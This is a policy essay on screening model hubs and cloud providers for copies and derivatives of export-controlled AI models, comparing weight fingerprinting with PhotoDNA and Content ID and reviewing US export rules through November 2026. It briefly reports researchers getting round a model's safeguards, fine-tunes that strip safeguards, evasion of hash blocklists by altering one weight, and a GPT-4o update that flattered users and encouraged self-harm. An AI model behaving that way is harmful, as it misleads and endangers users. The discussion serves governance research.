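# Screening Model Hubs and Cloud Providers for Derivatives of Controlled AI Models

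## Model weights, their derivatives and the platforms that carry them

Model screening is the proposal that companies that store and serve AI models should check them against a list of legally restricted models, much as some already check pictures and videos. Microsoft's PhotoDNA compares images with a database of known child-abuse material, and YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with recordings that copyright owners have registered. A screening system would compare each model with fingerprints (compact records of weights or behaviour) of the restricted models, looking for both exact copies and models built from them. People disagree about whether platforms should check every upload, check only when they run models for customers, or have no duty to check. Much of the disagreement is about what a model file is, what each kind of company can see of it, and which models governments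 have restricted so far.

A language model has an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of mathematical operations, and weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly each operation counts. To train the model, the developer starts with weights that produce gibberish, feeds in enormous quantities of data, and uses an algorithm to adjust the weights until the outputs improve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that weights need guarding because architectures and supporting code are often public or can be reverse engineered, whereas new weights for an advanced model take thousands of specialised chips and several months to produce.

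Anyone with a copy of the weights file, the matching code and a computer with enough memory can therefore run the same model as the developer. A model with seven billion weights takes up roughly 15 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and the much larger files of leading models can be copied just as exactly. The Bureau worried that whoever holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards the developer trained in, and that once one copy has been diverted, it is hard to prevent further diversion. A developer that serves a model from its own machines can cut off a user by closing the account.

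### Ways of making a derivative

Whoever has the file can also change it. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions, and the new weights usually stay very close to the old ones. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool for tracing the ancestry of model files, measures this closeness with a cosine, which is 1 when two long lists of numbers point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. One community fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.9998 against its parent. More extensive training changes the weights more, but statistical patterns across the layers still survive.

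Merging combines several models by arithmetic. In one common recipe the maker takes a base model B and two fine-tuned versions of it, W₁ and W₂, and computes

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

so that each version's changes enter at a strength λ that the maker chooses. The result is a weighted sum, and its proportions stay legible. For a merge of three models with a published recipe, Bin Adil and Aamir recovered the mixture to within 0.011, although they needed the true parents among their candidates to do it.

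Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A heavily quantised copy of Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, takes up 4.4 gigabytes. It scored 0.998 when compared with the full-precision original and 0.003 when compared with an unrelated model of the same shape. Pruning deletes weights that contribute little, and published tests have found signs of ancestry that survive it. Changing the number of layers makes ancestry harder to detect. SOLAR-10.7B extends a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the modelDNA tool, which does not try to align models of different depth, returned no match. Pruning whole layers would presumably also prevent the tool from finding a match.

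In distillation, the developer of a new model puts questions to an existing one and trains new weights on the answers. This copies no weights, so comparing the two models' weights cannot reveal the link, and any remaining evidence lies in how the models behave. Ordinary paid access to the existing model is enough, so a controlled model can have derivatives even if its weights never leave its developer's servers.

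### What each platform can see

A model hub, such as Hugging Face or the Chinese site ModelScope, stores files that people upload and lets others download them. Because it holds the complete files, it can inspect a model without running it. The common file format begins with an index of its contents, which let Bin Adil and Aamir download only 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-weight model. Their analysis took about two minutes without a specialised chip. A hub cannot see what people do with a file after they download it.

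Model hubs hold many poorly labelled files. Hugging Face held about 2.9 million repositories, or project folders, in July 2026. Uploaders may name a model's parent in a field on its page, but the site neither requires nor verifies the entry. Horwitz and colleagues, whose 2025 atlas of the site Bin Adil and Aamir cite, found that more than 60% of models had no documented parent. That figure is older than the July count, and some of those models may have been trained from scratch, so multiplying the two figures would not give a reliable count of hidden derivatives. Still, a hub cannot rely on the label to determine where a model came from. In June 2024, outsiders had to establish that a project named Llama3-V was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

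An inference host keeps the weights on its own servers, runs them and sends customers the answers. Like a hub, it can inspect the weight file. It can also test the model with questions, and it knows who its customers are and what they ask.

An infrastructure provider rents out machines that customers can load with whatever they like. It knows who pays, for how many chips and for how long, but normally has no legitimate reason to look at the customer's disks. The Bureau's 2025 guidance is consistent with this, since it did not require providers to open customers' files. A provider helping to train a listed model for a customer headquartered outside a group of allied countries was to ask whether the customer intended to export the weights, and then to apply for a licence or tell the customer to apply. If the weights were exported without a licence, the provider risked having aided the violation.

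These descriptions apply to services, and one company may sell several. Amazon rents out machines and also serves Anthropic's models, so it can see one model fully and almost nothing of another.

### What "controlled" has meant

In January 2025 the Bureau added category 4E091 to the US export-control list, covering the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. The total included fine-tuning but not gathering and preparing the data. The Bureau used the amount of computation as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, and the Bureau would by default refuse licences for countries outside the group of allies. The category also covered weights that foreign developers trained on chips subject to US rules, and those weights remained covered after further training or quantisation.

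The exemptions were broad. Published weights fell outside the category, and so did closed models built by training published weights further, as long as the additional training stayed within a limit. The rule's preamble set that limit at 2×10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. If matching that model took 2×10²⁶ operations, a company could add 5×10²⁵. A law-firm summary on Mondaq gives a lower limit, 10²⁵ operations or 10%. Closed models weaker than the best published one were also exempt, so the bar for control would have risen as open models improved. On the natural reading, a distilled model would also have fallen outside the category unless its own training passed the threshold, because the category counted the operations spent on the model itself.

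The Bureau never enforced 4E091 or its extension to foreign-made weights. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce them, but it left the text in the regulations. According to a National Law Review article, officials could have revived the category without notice. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau released a new rule, due to take effect three days later, that is mainly about remote access to advanced chips. The rule also removes 4E091 and the extension, according to a later article (National Law Review, 2026).

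By November the Commerce Department, the Bureau's parent, had restricted two models by another route. On 9 June 2026 the US developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and, to a small group of partners in defensive cybersecurity, Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the department sent the company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular exporter needs a licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the licence requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company disabled both models for everyone the same day because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality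 in real time.

The trigger was a report in which Amazon researchers got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays the finding down, saying that weaker models found the same flaws in the company's tests. This is the developer's assessment of its own product, though the post adds that government testers rated the safeguards extraordinarily strong. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. A third, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

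Lawyers were startled by the breadth of the first letter, which Just Security called unprecedented. Such letters usually concern dealings with specific counterparties. Lawyers were also startled that the letter treated answering queries over the internet as an export. The 2025 rule had deliberately left that kind of access alone, and the Bureau had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software without a transfer of the technology was not an export. Mayer Brown adds that a bill before Congress would grant the power that the letter relied on. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

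Under 4E091, a model hub would have had a file to screen for. The June letters instead restricted who could use models on servers run by Anthropic and its cloud partners. They therefore affected the platforms serving Fable 5, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and left hubs with no files to screen for.

### What a reference list could hold

Stolen closed weights are the simplest entry for a reference list. If somebody copied Mythos 5 out of a data centre, hardly anyone outside the company and its partners would have an honest reason to hold the file, so an exact match would be close to proof of wrongdoing. Trade-secret and computer-crime law can apply to the thief, and trade-secret law can sometimes apply to a recipient who knows where the file came from, but neither requires platforms to search for it. Now that 4E091 is gone, US export regulations have no standing category for such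 weights, although the department could send another letter.

Weights licensed to named users are harder to screen for, because the same file is lawful in one account and unlawful in another. A platform would need both the fingerprint and an up-to-date list of who may hold the model. 4E091 had the beginnings of such an arrangement, since it let companies from allied countries receive listed weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The remaining restrictions are mostly contractual and bind only the people who signed the contract. Whether copyright protects weights is unsettled. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week a copy was circulating on a public file-sharing network among people who had not agreed to any terms. More recently, a January 2026 regulation on sales of H200-class chips to China requires cloud companies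 to promise not to transfer weights trained on them.

The remaining candidate is an open model that a government decides to restrict after its release. No US law currently imposes such a restriction. The Bureau exempted published weights in 2025 because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. About six months earlier, the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had advised the government to keep gathering evidence and to act if the risks grew. The White House's voluntary review framework for new models also leaves out open weights, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. China has drafted an export catalogue, but the draft is not binding.

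A later restriction of this kind would also have a different effect on a hub. According to the National Law Review article, Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the base of roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face. If a government put Qwen on a reference list, even an error-free test would flag a large part of the site, and nearly all of that work would be material people had the right to publish when they uploaded it.

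## The case for checking every upload, as PhotoDNA and Content ID do

The case for checking every upload to a model hub is that one company can still stop the file at that point. Stopping it then guards against every later use, including use on people's own machines, which no other platform would see. YouTube has checked videos this way with Content ID since 2007, and many platforms have checked pictures with PhotoDNA since 2009.

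### Matching pictures with PhotoDNA

The same photographs of child abuse circulate for years, so a platform that can recognise pictures investigators have already seen will find a lot of material without having to judge new pictures. Ordinary file hashes are poorly suited to this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short string of characters. Identical files always give the same string, but saving a photograph at slightly lower quality gives a completely different one. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, which produces a hash that changes only slightly when the picture changes slightly.

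Microsoft has not published the full method, but Farid and outside researchers have described the main steps. The software converts the picture to greyscale and resizes it to a standard format, so that changes of colour or resolution make little difference. It then divides the picture into a grid and measures how sharply the brightness changes in each part. These measurements become a list of 144 numbers between 0 and 255, which is the hash. To compare an uploaded picture's hash *a* with a listed hash *b*, a platform can add up the squared differences

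D = (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₁₄₄ − b₁₄₄)²

and treat the pictures as copies if D falls below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold catches more altered copies and also more unrelated pictures. Heavy cropping can push a copy past any sensible threshold, and the method is no help with a new picture that nobody has listed.

Child-protection organisations keep the hash lists. The best known are the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, which check material before they add its hash. Platforms receive only the hashes, not the images. The IWF offers its list to AI companies so that they can block known abuse images that users upload to their tools (*Generative AI Model Providers*). Several large platforms also share a hash database of terrorist material.

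A US company that finds abuse images must report them to NCMEC, but the law does not require it to search for them. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024. That total includes material that companies found without PhotoDNA, and there seems to be no public count of PhotoDNA matches alone. Companies check far more files than they report. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report for the child-safety organisation Thorn, records Google's statement that companies use its own free tools, which include a video-matching system, to analyse billions of pictures and videos a month.

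### Matching videos with Content ID

Copyright owners that qualify for Content ID, such as record companies and film studios, give YouTube a reference copy of each work and choose what should happen when somebody else's video matches it. YouTube computes a fingerprint of the reference's sound and picture, compares every new upload with these fingerprints, and searches older videos when a new reference arrives. The owner can block the matching video, leave it up and track its audience, or take its advertising revenue. Owners can make different choices for different countries and exempt channels that have their permission.

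YouTube's copyright transparency report lists more than two billion Content ID claims in 2024, and copyright owners chose to monetise about nine in ten of them. A claim records a match rather than a court's finding, and uploaders can dispute it, so the number of claims does not measure accuracy. But it shows that a single platform can compare every upload with a very large reference collection and act on the results automatically.

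### The same steps for a model file

A hub could follow much the same sequence. First, someone, probably a government agency or a clearing house like NCMEC, would have to keep a reference list with fingerprints of each controlled model and the conditions on who may have it. When a user uploaded a model, the hub would keep the files private until it had computed their fingerprints and compared them with the list. A SHA-256 hash is enough to identify an exact copy. A fine-tuned or quantised copy has a different hash, so the hub would also need fingerprints of the weights, like those the modelDNA tool computes. The accuracy of weight fingerprints is much less settled than that of hashes.

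The hub would publish a file that matched nothing, probably within minutes. If a file was an exact copy of stolen weights, the hub would hold it and tell whoever kept the list. If a file partly resembled a listed model, the hub could hold it while a reviewer asked the uploader where the model came from, or publish it and review it afterwards. The hub would also store every fingerprint, so that when a new model was added to the list, it could search its whole collection without reading millions of large files again.

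*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) describes how Hugging Face already scans every uploaded file with ClamAV, an open-source virus checker that looks for known malware signatures. The site also inspects files in Python's pickle format, which can run hidden code when opened, searches for passwords and keys left in by accident, and uses model scanners from two security companies, Protect AI and JFrog. Comparing uploads with controlled models would therefore add one more check to an existing process. Other hubs do less. Kaggle, which Google owns, documents no malware or pickle scanning of users' models, and PyTorch Hub stores no models itself but links to projects on GitHub.

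Virus scanners look for harmful code, though, and a controlled model's file may contain none. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied the code that runs when people load models from five hubs, and they call automated scanning insufficient even for finding harmful code. Hugging Face also seems to focus much less on what models do than on whether their files are safe to open. For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined the site's most-liked demonstration apps, up to 100 in each of 14 categories. Among those that produce images or video, 3% had code that checked the output. This figure is approximate because a language model read the code.

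Checking every upload appears to need only modest computing power. Hugging Face had about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to Siddiq and colleagues, and about 2.9 million by July, an increase of roughly 4,400 a day. That rate is probably too high, since Digregorio and colleagues had already reported over 2.1 million in 2025. Bin Adil and Aamir needed two minutes for a seven-billion-weight model. At that speed, 4,400 uploads a day would keep six or seven ordinary machines busy around the clock, and a first pass through the existing collection would take a hundred machines about forty days. Larger models take longer, and the people who review the matches would probably cost more than the machines.

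Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) sound more pessimistic in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They judge that nobody can yet trace ancestry across a whole site, because current methods would need millions of comparisons between pairs of models and thousands of new models may arrive each day. But a hub that only checks whether a file descends from one of twenty listed models needs twenty comparisons per upload, and they accept that testing whether two particular models are independent takes little compute. Their other objections still apply to this smaller task. Existing methods mostly assume a single parent, so they handle merges badly, and they do not deal systematically with distillation or with people who deliberately hide a model's origin.

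### Acting before the downloads begin

Hubs can also remove a model after somebody complains, and much of their moderation has worked this way. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes several cases at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for image-generating models. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had made it by further training an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Hugging Face had no policy that covered it. After three days its chief executive stepped in and offered to leave the model up with restrictions. The staff later decided to block it, but until then anyone could download it with a click.

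Taking down one copy leaves the others up. In 2019 GitHub removed versions of DeepNude, a program that made fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, but Gorwa and Veale still found several copycat projects there in autumn 2023. When Civitai began removing models of real people, one user wrote that they had spent an hour downloading every celebrity model on their favourites list in case it disappeared.

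Casper and colleagues illustrate the problem with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, because people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month and would have kept their copies. For the same reason, taking down a controlled model a week late may achieve very little.

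A reference list would not have stopped GPT-4chan, because matching only catches models already on the list and GPT-4chan was new. This matters less for controlled models, which a government or developer will usually have identified before a copy escapes. If someone uploaded a stolen copy of a listed model to a hub, an exact match could block it on the first attempt.

Matching would also spare hubs some awkward judgements. Hugging Face has relied on licences that forbid particular uses, such as making realistic fakes of people without disclosing that they are fake, and Gorwa and Veale point out that the platform then has to decide what counts as realistic. Whether a file descends from a listed model is a narrower question, because the people who keep the list have already decided which models belong on it and the hub does not need to guess what a user intends.

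### Where models differ from pictures

Almost nobody can legally possess an abuse image, so a PhotoDNA match is enough without knowing who uploaded the picture. When a model is licensed to named users, whether an upload is allowed depends on who uploaded it. Content ID is the better precedent for such models because owners can exempt particular channels and set different rules for different countries. Hubs already have a basic version of this. When Meta released Llama 2, Hugging Face limited downloads to people whose email addresses were on a list supplied from outside the site. Gorwa and Veale doubt that such gates prevent much abuse while hubs do not verify contact details. A licence under export law would surely need better proof of identity than an email address, and the hub would have to keep checking it for as long as the file was available.

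A single check at upload would not be enough, because a licensee might lawfully store a controlled model in a private project on a hub and then make the project public by mistake. The hub would have to run the check again whenever somebody changed who could see the file. It would also have to check private storage if the aim is to stop unlicensed people from holding the weights at all. Civitai introduced a private storage feature called Vault in 2024 and advertised that users would keep access to a model even after the site had deleted it.

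A harder problem is that matching weights can show a model's ancestry but not how it behaves. PhotoDNA's threshold works because pictures with similar hashes look alike, and appearance is what matters, but two models with nearly identical weights may behave quite differently. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and most of these would still match their parents. A controlled model cut down to sort invoices could also still match, even if it could no longer do whatever worried the government. A distilled model can behave much like its source without matching any controlled model.

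A person reviewing a PhotoDNA match can usually tell within seconds of looking at the picture whether the software was right. A reviewer can't tell what an AI model can do by looking at its file, and has to run tests on it instead. Casper and colleagues list the testing of thousands of models at a reasonable cost as an unsolved problem.

The best reply is that the law may cover a model because of where it came from, regardless of its behaviour, as the abandoned 4E091 did with some foreign-made weights. Evidence of ancestry would then be enough to show that the rule applies, and a hub would not need to test what the derivative can do. Such a rule is easier to enforce but cruder, since it would also cover the invoice sorter. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to govern than ordinary uploads because they are both content and tools. Matching at upload treats a model as content, which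 hubs know how to handle.

Content ID also depends on cooperation. Record companies hand over their recordings because they have already published them and earn money from the matches. The developer of a secret model has good reason not to share the weights, and a central store of unreleased models would be an obvious target for thieves. The developer could instead supply only fingerprints, just as NCMEC supplies hashes and keeps the pictures. This works well for exact copies, since nobody can reconstruct a weight file from its SHA-256 hash.

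A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning has to contain some information about the weights, and PhotoDNA's history suggests that such information can leak. In 2021 the programmer Anish Athalye trained a neural network that turned PhotoDNA hashes back into blurry but often recognisable thumbnails. Nobody could reconstruct billions of weights from a few hundred numbers, but a thief might be able to use those numbers to test whether an altered copy would match. A sensible list keeper would therefore run the comparison itself or restrict who could see the fingerprints. Developers have a motive to take part, because a company that has lost control of its weights wants the hubs to recognise them. If a government later restricts an open model, the difficulty does not arise, because anyone can compute the fingerprint from the public file.

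### Model blocklists in use

Model matching already exists on a small scale in child protection. Thorn keeps a hash list of models it has verified as optimised for producing abuse images, for example through training on real ones. Invoke, which makes image-generation software, was using the list by October 2024, according to Thorn (2025). Invoke blocks listed models from both its online service and its self-installed version, and re-checks the models in its online service when the list grows.

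Civitai built its own blocklist. According to Portnoff (2024), *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*, in July 2024 it was removing models that users reported and blocking anyone from uploading them again. It did not search the models it already hosted, and it had no system for testing new ones. It had considered loading each upload onto isolated machines, giving it fixed prompts and scanning the results, but said it lacked the hardware to do this for every model that arrived each day. By the 2025 report, it had added a daily search of the models it hosted.

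The reported numbers are small. Between joining Thorn's programme in April 2024 and the 2025 report, Civitai blocked 380 attempts to upload models optimised for abuse images and removed 258 such models it was already hosting. Invoke blocked none and found none in its online service, and it cannot count attempts in the version that people run themselves. The companies supplied all these figures, and Thorn did not audit them. Civitai's total of 380 also conflicts with Thorn's summary for October 2024, which had already put its blocked uploads at over 400.

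Even with that doubt, the Civitai figures show that people kept trying to upload models the site had banned, roughly one a day, and that a simple list stopped them. The figures cannot show how many people got through by changing the file slightly. If the lists hold ordinary file hashes, as the name suggests, changing a single weight would be enough to get past them. Invoke's zero could mean that nobody tried, or that those who did altered the file first.

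Building the list took more effort than matching uploads against it. Civitai asks users who report a model for evidence that the model itself produced the offending picture. Invoke says it cannot reliably tell a model built to undress people in photographs from a general model that can also do so, so it relies on policing users there. A list of controlled models would be easier to start, since the developer knows exactly which weights it lost.

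The case of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model whose training data included abuse images, is closer to the question of how to treat derivatives. Portnoff and Simpson cite evidence that it was the most popular base model among offenders on the dark web in November 2024. Portnoff's 2024 report called on Civitai to add safeguards to every version and derivative of the model on its site or remove them. The 2025 report found that Civitai was still testing how to extend its safeguards to all of these models. In IEEE Spectrum, campaigners asked Hugging Face and Civitai why they were hosting the model and its derivatives. These requests show how quickly action against one popular model becomes action against a large part of a hub, though they did not involve fingerprints.

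Separate lists also let a model banned from one hub reappear on another. After Civitai banned models that imitate real people, somebody copied much of the banned material to Hugging Face as an archive, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes the archivists' website, where visitors can enter the SHA-256 hash of a deleted Civitai model and get a link to the copy on Hugging Face. If Civitai had shared the hashes of its banned models, Hugging Face could have used them to block unaltered copies at upload.

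Hugging Face, Civitai, Stability AI and Amazon's AI division helped with Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), which recommends precautions at each stage of a model's life. Hugging Face is not among the eleven companies whose commitments Portnoff and Simpson followed a year later. Casper and colleagues, whose group includes a Hugging Face researcher, come closest to a general proposal. They want hubs to have better tools for finding models that break the hubs' rules, and suggest that these could include methods for tracing ancestry, which could also help to enforce licences. They present this as a research problem and do not ask for a legal duty to screen.

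Nobody seems to have published a complete design for matching uploads against a list of legally controlled models, and no hub or government appears to have adopted one.

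## The case for checking only at cloud and inference providers

A narrower proposal would require checks only by companies that run large models for others. People could go on uploading, copying and altering model files on hubs as they do now. The argument is that checks at upload can do nothing about copies that have already escaped. But a model has to run somewhere to be useful, and a very large one probably runs in a data centre whose owner bills its customers and has a legal address.

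Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work afterward, though only at the right chokepoints. He begins with the June order against Anthropic, which worked within a day because the company and its cloud partners ran the two models on their own servers.

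A host can investigate a model better than a hub can, because it can also send prompts to the model and knows who is paying. If a government later adds a model to the reference list, the host can stop serving it the same day. Hosts would often have less to check, too, because many serve fine-tuned models as adapters, which are small files of adjustments that the host applies to a base model it already has in memory. The host then knows the base model of every customer's version without running any test. Checking only at hosts would not affect people who study a pruned model on a workstation or share it with colleagues.

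Many people pay others to run models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from November 2026, notes that the three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, so some of these customers could presumably have downloaded them but chose not to. The ranking covers only one marketplace, though, and doesn't show what share of all use passes through hosts.

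### How much memory a large model needs

To answer questions at a useful speed, a computer has to keep all of a model's weights in memory. The space they take up is

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot. At 4 bits (half a byte) each, those weights take up 1.4 terabytes. A model with seven billion weights takes up 3.5 gigabytes at the same precision. Real files are somewhat larger because the common formats keep some weights at higher precision. The compressed copy of Mistral 7B, for example, takes up 4.4 gigabytes. Running a model also requires working memory for each conversation.

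A laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory or a cheap gaming card can run the smaller model. The weights of the larger model, K3, would alone fill 17.5 of Nvidia's H100s, data-centre chips from 2022 with 80 gigabytes of fast memory each. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so an operator would need three servers. A server with eight of the newer B200 chips has about 1,440 gigabytes, which fits the weights but leaves only 40 gigabytes for conversations that can each run to a million tokens (word fragments). An operator with many customers would want at least two of these B200 servers, which cost several hundred thousand dollars each.

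K3 can be run more cheaply from ordinary server memory, but slowly. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights for each token, about 104 billion according to Moonshot. At 4 bits per weight, that is 52 gigabytes to read per token. A server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory could hold the whole model, and if it read that memory at 500 gigabytes a second, it could produce at most about ten tokens a second. One patient user could accept that speed, but a company with thousands of customers could not. These figures support the narrower proposal for large-scale use of very large models, but they do not show that nobody can run such models privately. The proposal does not cover small models run at home.

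The argument also has a gap, because a firm that needs a data centre to run K3 does not necessarily need a provider that can see the model. The firm can rent two suitable servers and load the files itself, and what the provider can then see depends on which service the firm has bought.

### What each cloud service can see

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell several kinds of access to the same chips.

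| Service | Who loads the model | What the provider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Managed model service | Provider | Weights, questions and answers, customer's account |
| Custom-model import | Provider, from the customer's files | Weights, questions and answers, customer's account |
| Rented machines | Customer | Account, number of chips, hours, volume of traffic |
| Encrypted computing | Customer | Much the same as for rented machines |

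In a managed service such as Amazon's Bedrock, the provider chooses which models to offer, runs them and charges for use. Amazon copies each outside developer's model into accounts that its own staff operate and the developer cannot enter, so it holds the weights even of closed models such as Anthropic's. Screening would be mostly paperwork, because the provider already knows the name and maker of every model it offers. It would have to check whether any of them was controlled and whether a particular customer had permission to use it. Providers also run automated abuse checks on customers' questions and the models' answers, though they promise to limit who can read this text.

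A custom-model import service lets customers bring their own weights. The customer puts the files in cloud storage, and the provider's software reads them, checks that it supports the architecture and runs the model. Customers can encrypt the files with a key they control, but they have to let the service use the key to load the model. Fingerprints would be most useful here, because the provider has the files but does not know where they came from. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. If a customer imported a model like that under a new name, the provider could identify its parent only through the customer or by comparing the weights.

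Renting a machine is much more private. Amazon designed Nitro, the system underneath most of its rented machines, so that its own staff cannot log in to the host or read a customer's memory. The provider has only billing records and a rough measure of the data going in and out. These records can help identify a large training run, which occupies many linked chips for weeks. But they reveal little about a model that is answering questions, because K3 and any other model of its size would produce similar bills.

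A provider could look inside a rented machine only by scanning the customer's disk or requiring the customer to install monitoring software. Banks and hospitals rent machines partly because providers don't do this, and a customer with something to hide could encrypt the disk.

Making a derivative can be just as hard to notice. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China says that anyone can remove the safeguards from the latest open-weight model by Zhipu, a Chinese developer, with a few thousand dollars of computing. A bill that size would not attract attention at a large cloud company.

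Confidential computing backs the provider's promises with a technical barrier. The processor encrypts the machine's memory while it runs, using a key that stays inside the chip, so an administrator who copied the memory would get scrambled data. The customer can also request a signed report from the chip showing what software it started with, and send the key that decrypts the weights only if the report is as expected. Nvidia introduced this feature on the H100, and Google and Microsoft rent out machines that have it.

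In principle, the signed report could also help with screening. A regulator might accept it as proof that an approved program had compared the weights with the reference list, and the provider would learn the result without seeing the model. The report would also have to prove that the customer then ran those same weights. No cloud company seems to offer this.

Google's handling of K3 shows how easily these categories overlap. International Business Times UK's *Google Helps Chinese Firm Accused by White House of Copying US AI* reports that Google Cloud added the model to a catalogue, with instructions for running it on rented machines with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200. Google presumably knows which customers start K3 from the catalogue, but a customer who copied the same files from a hub onto the same machines would look like any other tenant.

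Moonshot's licence may make the large hosts easier to identify. According to the same article, a company with a model-hosting business and more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can sell access to K3. Moonshot should therefore have a list of the biggest lawful hosts, though a US regulator would have trouble getting it.

Even a provider that noticed something suspicious might hesitate to report it. The House Select Committee on China, in promoting a bill on cloud access to chips, says that legal risks dissuade companies from giving customers' content or records to the government. The committee has an interest in making the problem sound severe, but US privacy law does restrict what providers may hand over voluntarily. A duty to screen would need to come with permission to report.

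### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on remote access to advanced chips, which also removed category 4E091, is the closest thing the United States has to a screening requirement for cloud companies, but it covers customers and computing power, not models.

The rule addresses a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in other countries, and data centres in Malaysia and its neighbours grew to meet the demand. Under the new section of the regulations, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre abroad that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or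 in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

Total processing performance measures how fast a chip can do the arithmetic of neural networks. It is twice the peak number of multiply-and-add operations, times the number of bits in each. A second article in the National Law Review (2026) gives 15,832 units for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200, so a data centre would cross the threshold with 758 H100s, 334 B200s, or five of Nvidia's racks of 72 B200-type chips. The count includes linked data centres that share their work. The 2025 rule would have let a company receive more than twice the threshold amount each year without a licence, although that limit applied to shipments and the new one applies to access.

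As well as checking the data centre itself, a chip seller must obtain the data centre's checks on its own customers, including who ultimately owns them, and be able to show these checks to the Bureau. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the Bureau presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt before the sale.

Data-centre operators have duties too. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an operator can be liable even if it had no part in importing the chips, because the Bureau treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to the listed companies must get a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect if they want to continue. The rule is set to take effect on 19 November 2026, which would make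 the deadline 17 February 2027. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect immediately on 16 November, which would make the deadline three days earlier, but both law-firm accounts tie the effective date to publication in the Federal Register.

Two hypothetical customers show how this rule differs from model screening. A Chinese company that wants 400 B200s in a Malaysian data centre to forecast the weather would trigger the licence requirement, since the chips add up to 14.4 million units, but a Norwegian company running a stolen copy of Mythos 5 on 16 of the same chips would not.

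The threshold is also far above what it takes to serve a large model. A server with eight B200s counts for 288,000 units, or 2.4% of the threshold, and has just enough memory to hold K3 at 4 bits. A Chinese company could rent 41 such servers abroad and stay below the threshold. An older control might still apply if the company used more than half of the data centre's computing power. The Bureau now says this control has covered remote use since 2023.

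WilmerHale reads the rule as also covering data centres whose permitted customers train or provide models for companies in the embargoed countries. This is as close as the rule comes to covering models, and it still depends on who receives the service, regardless of which model they receive.

The rule also does not cover chips inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report some of their large training runs, but the proposal never took effect.

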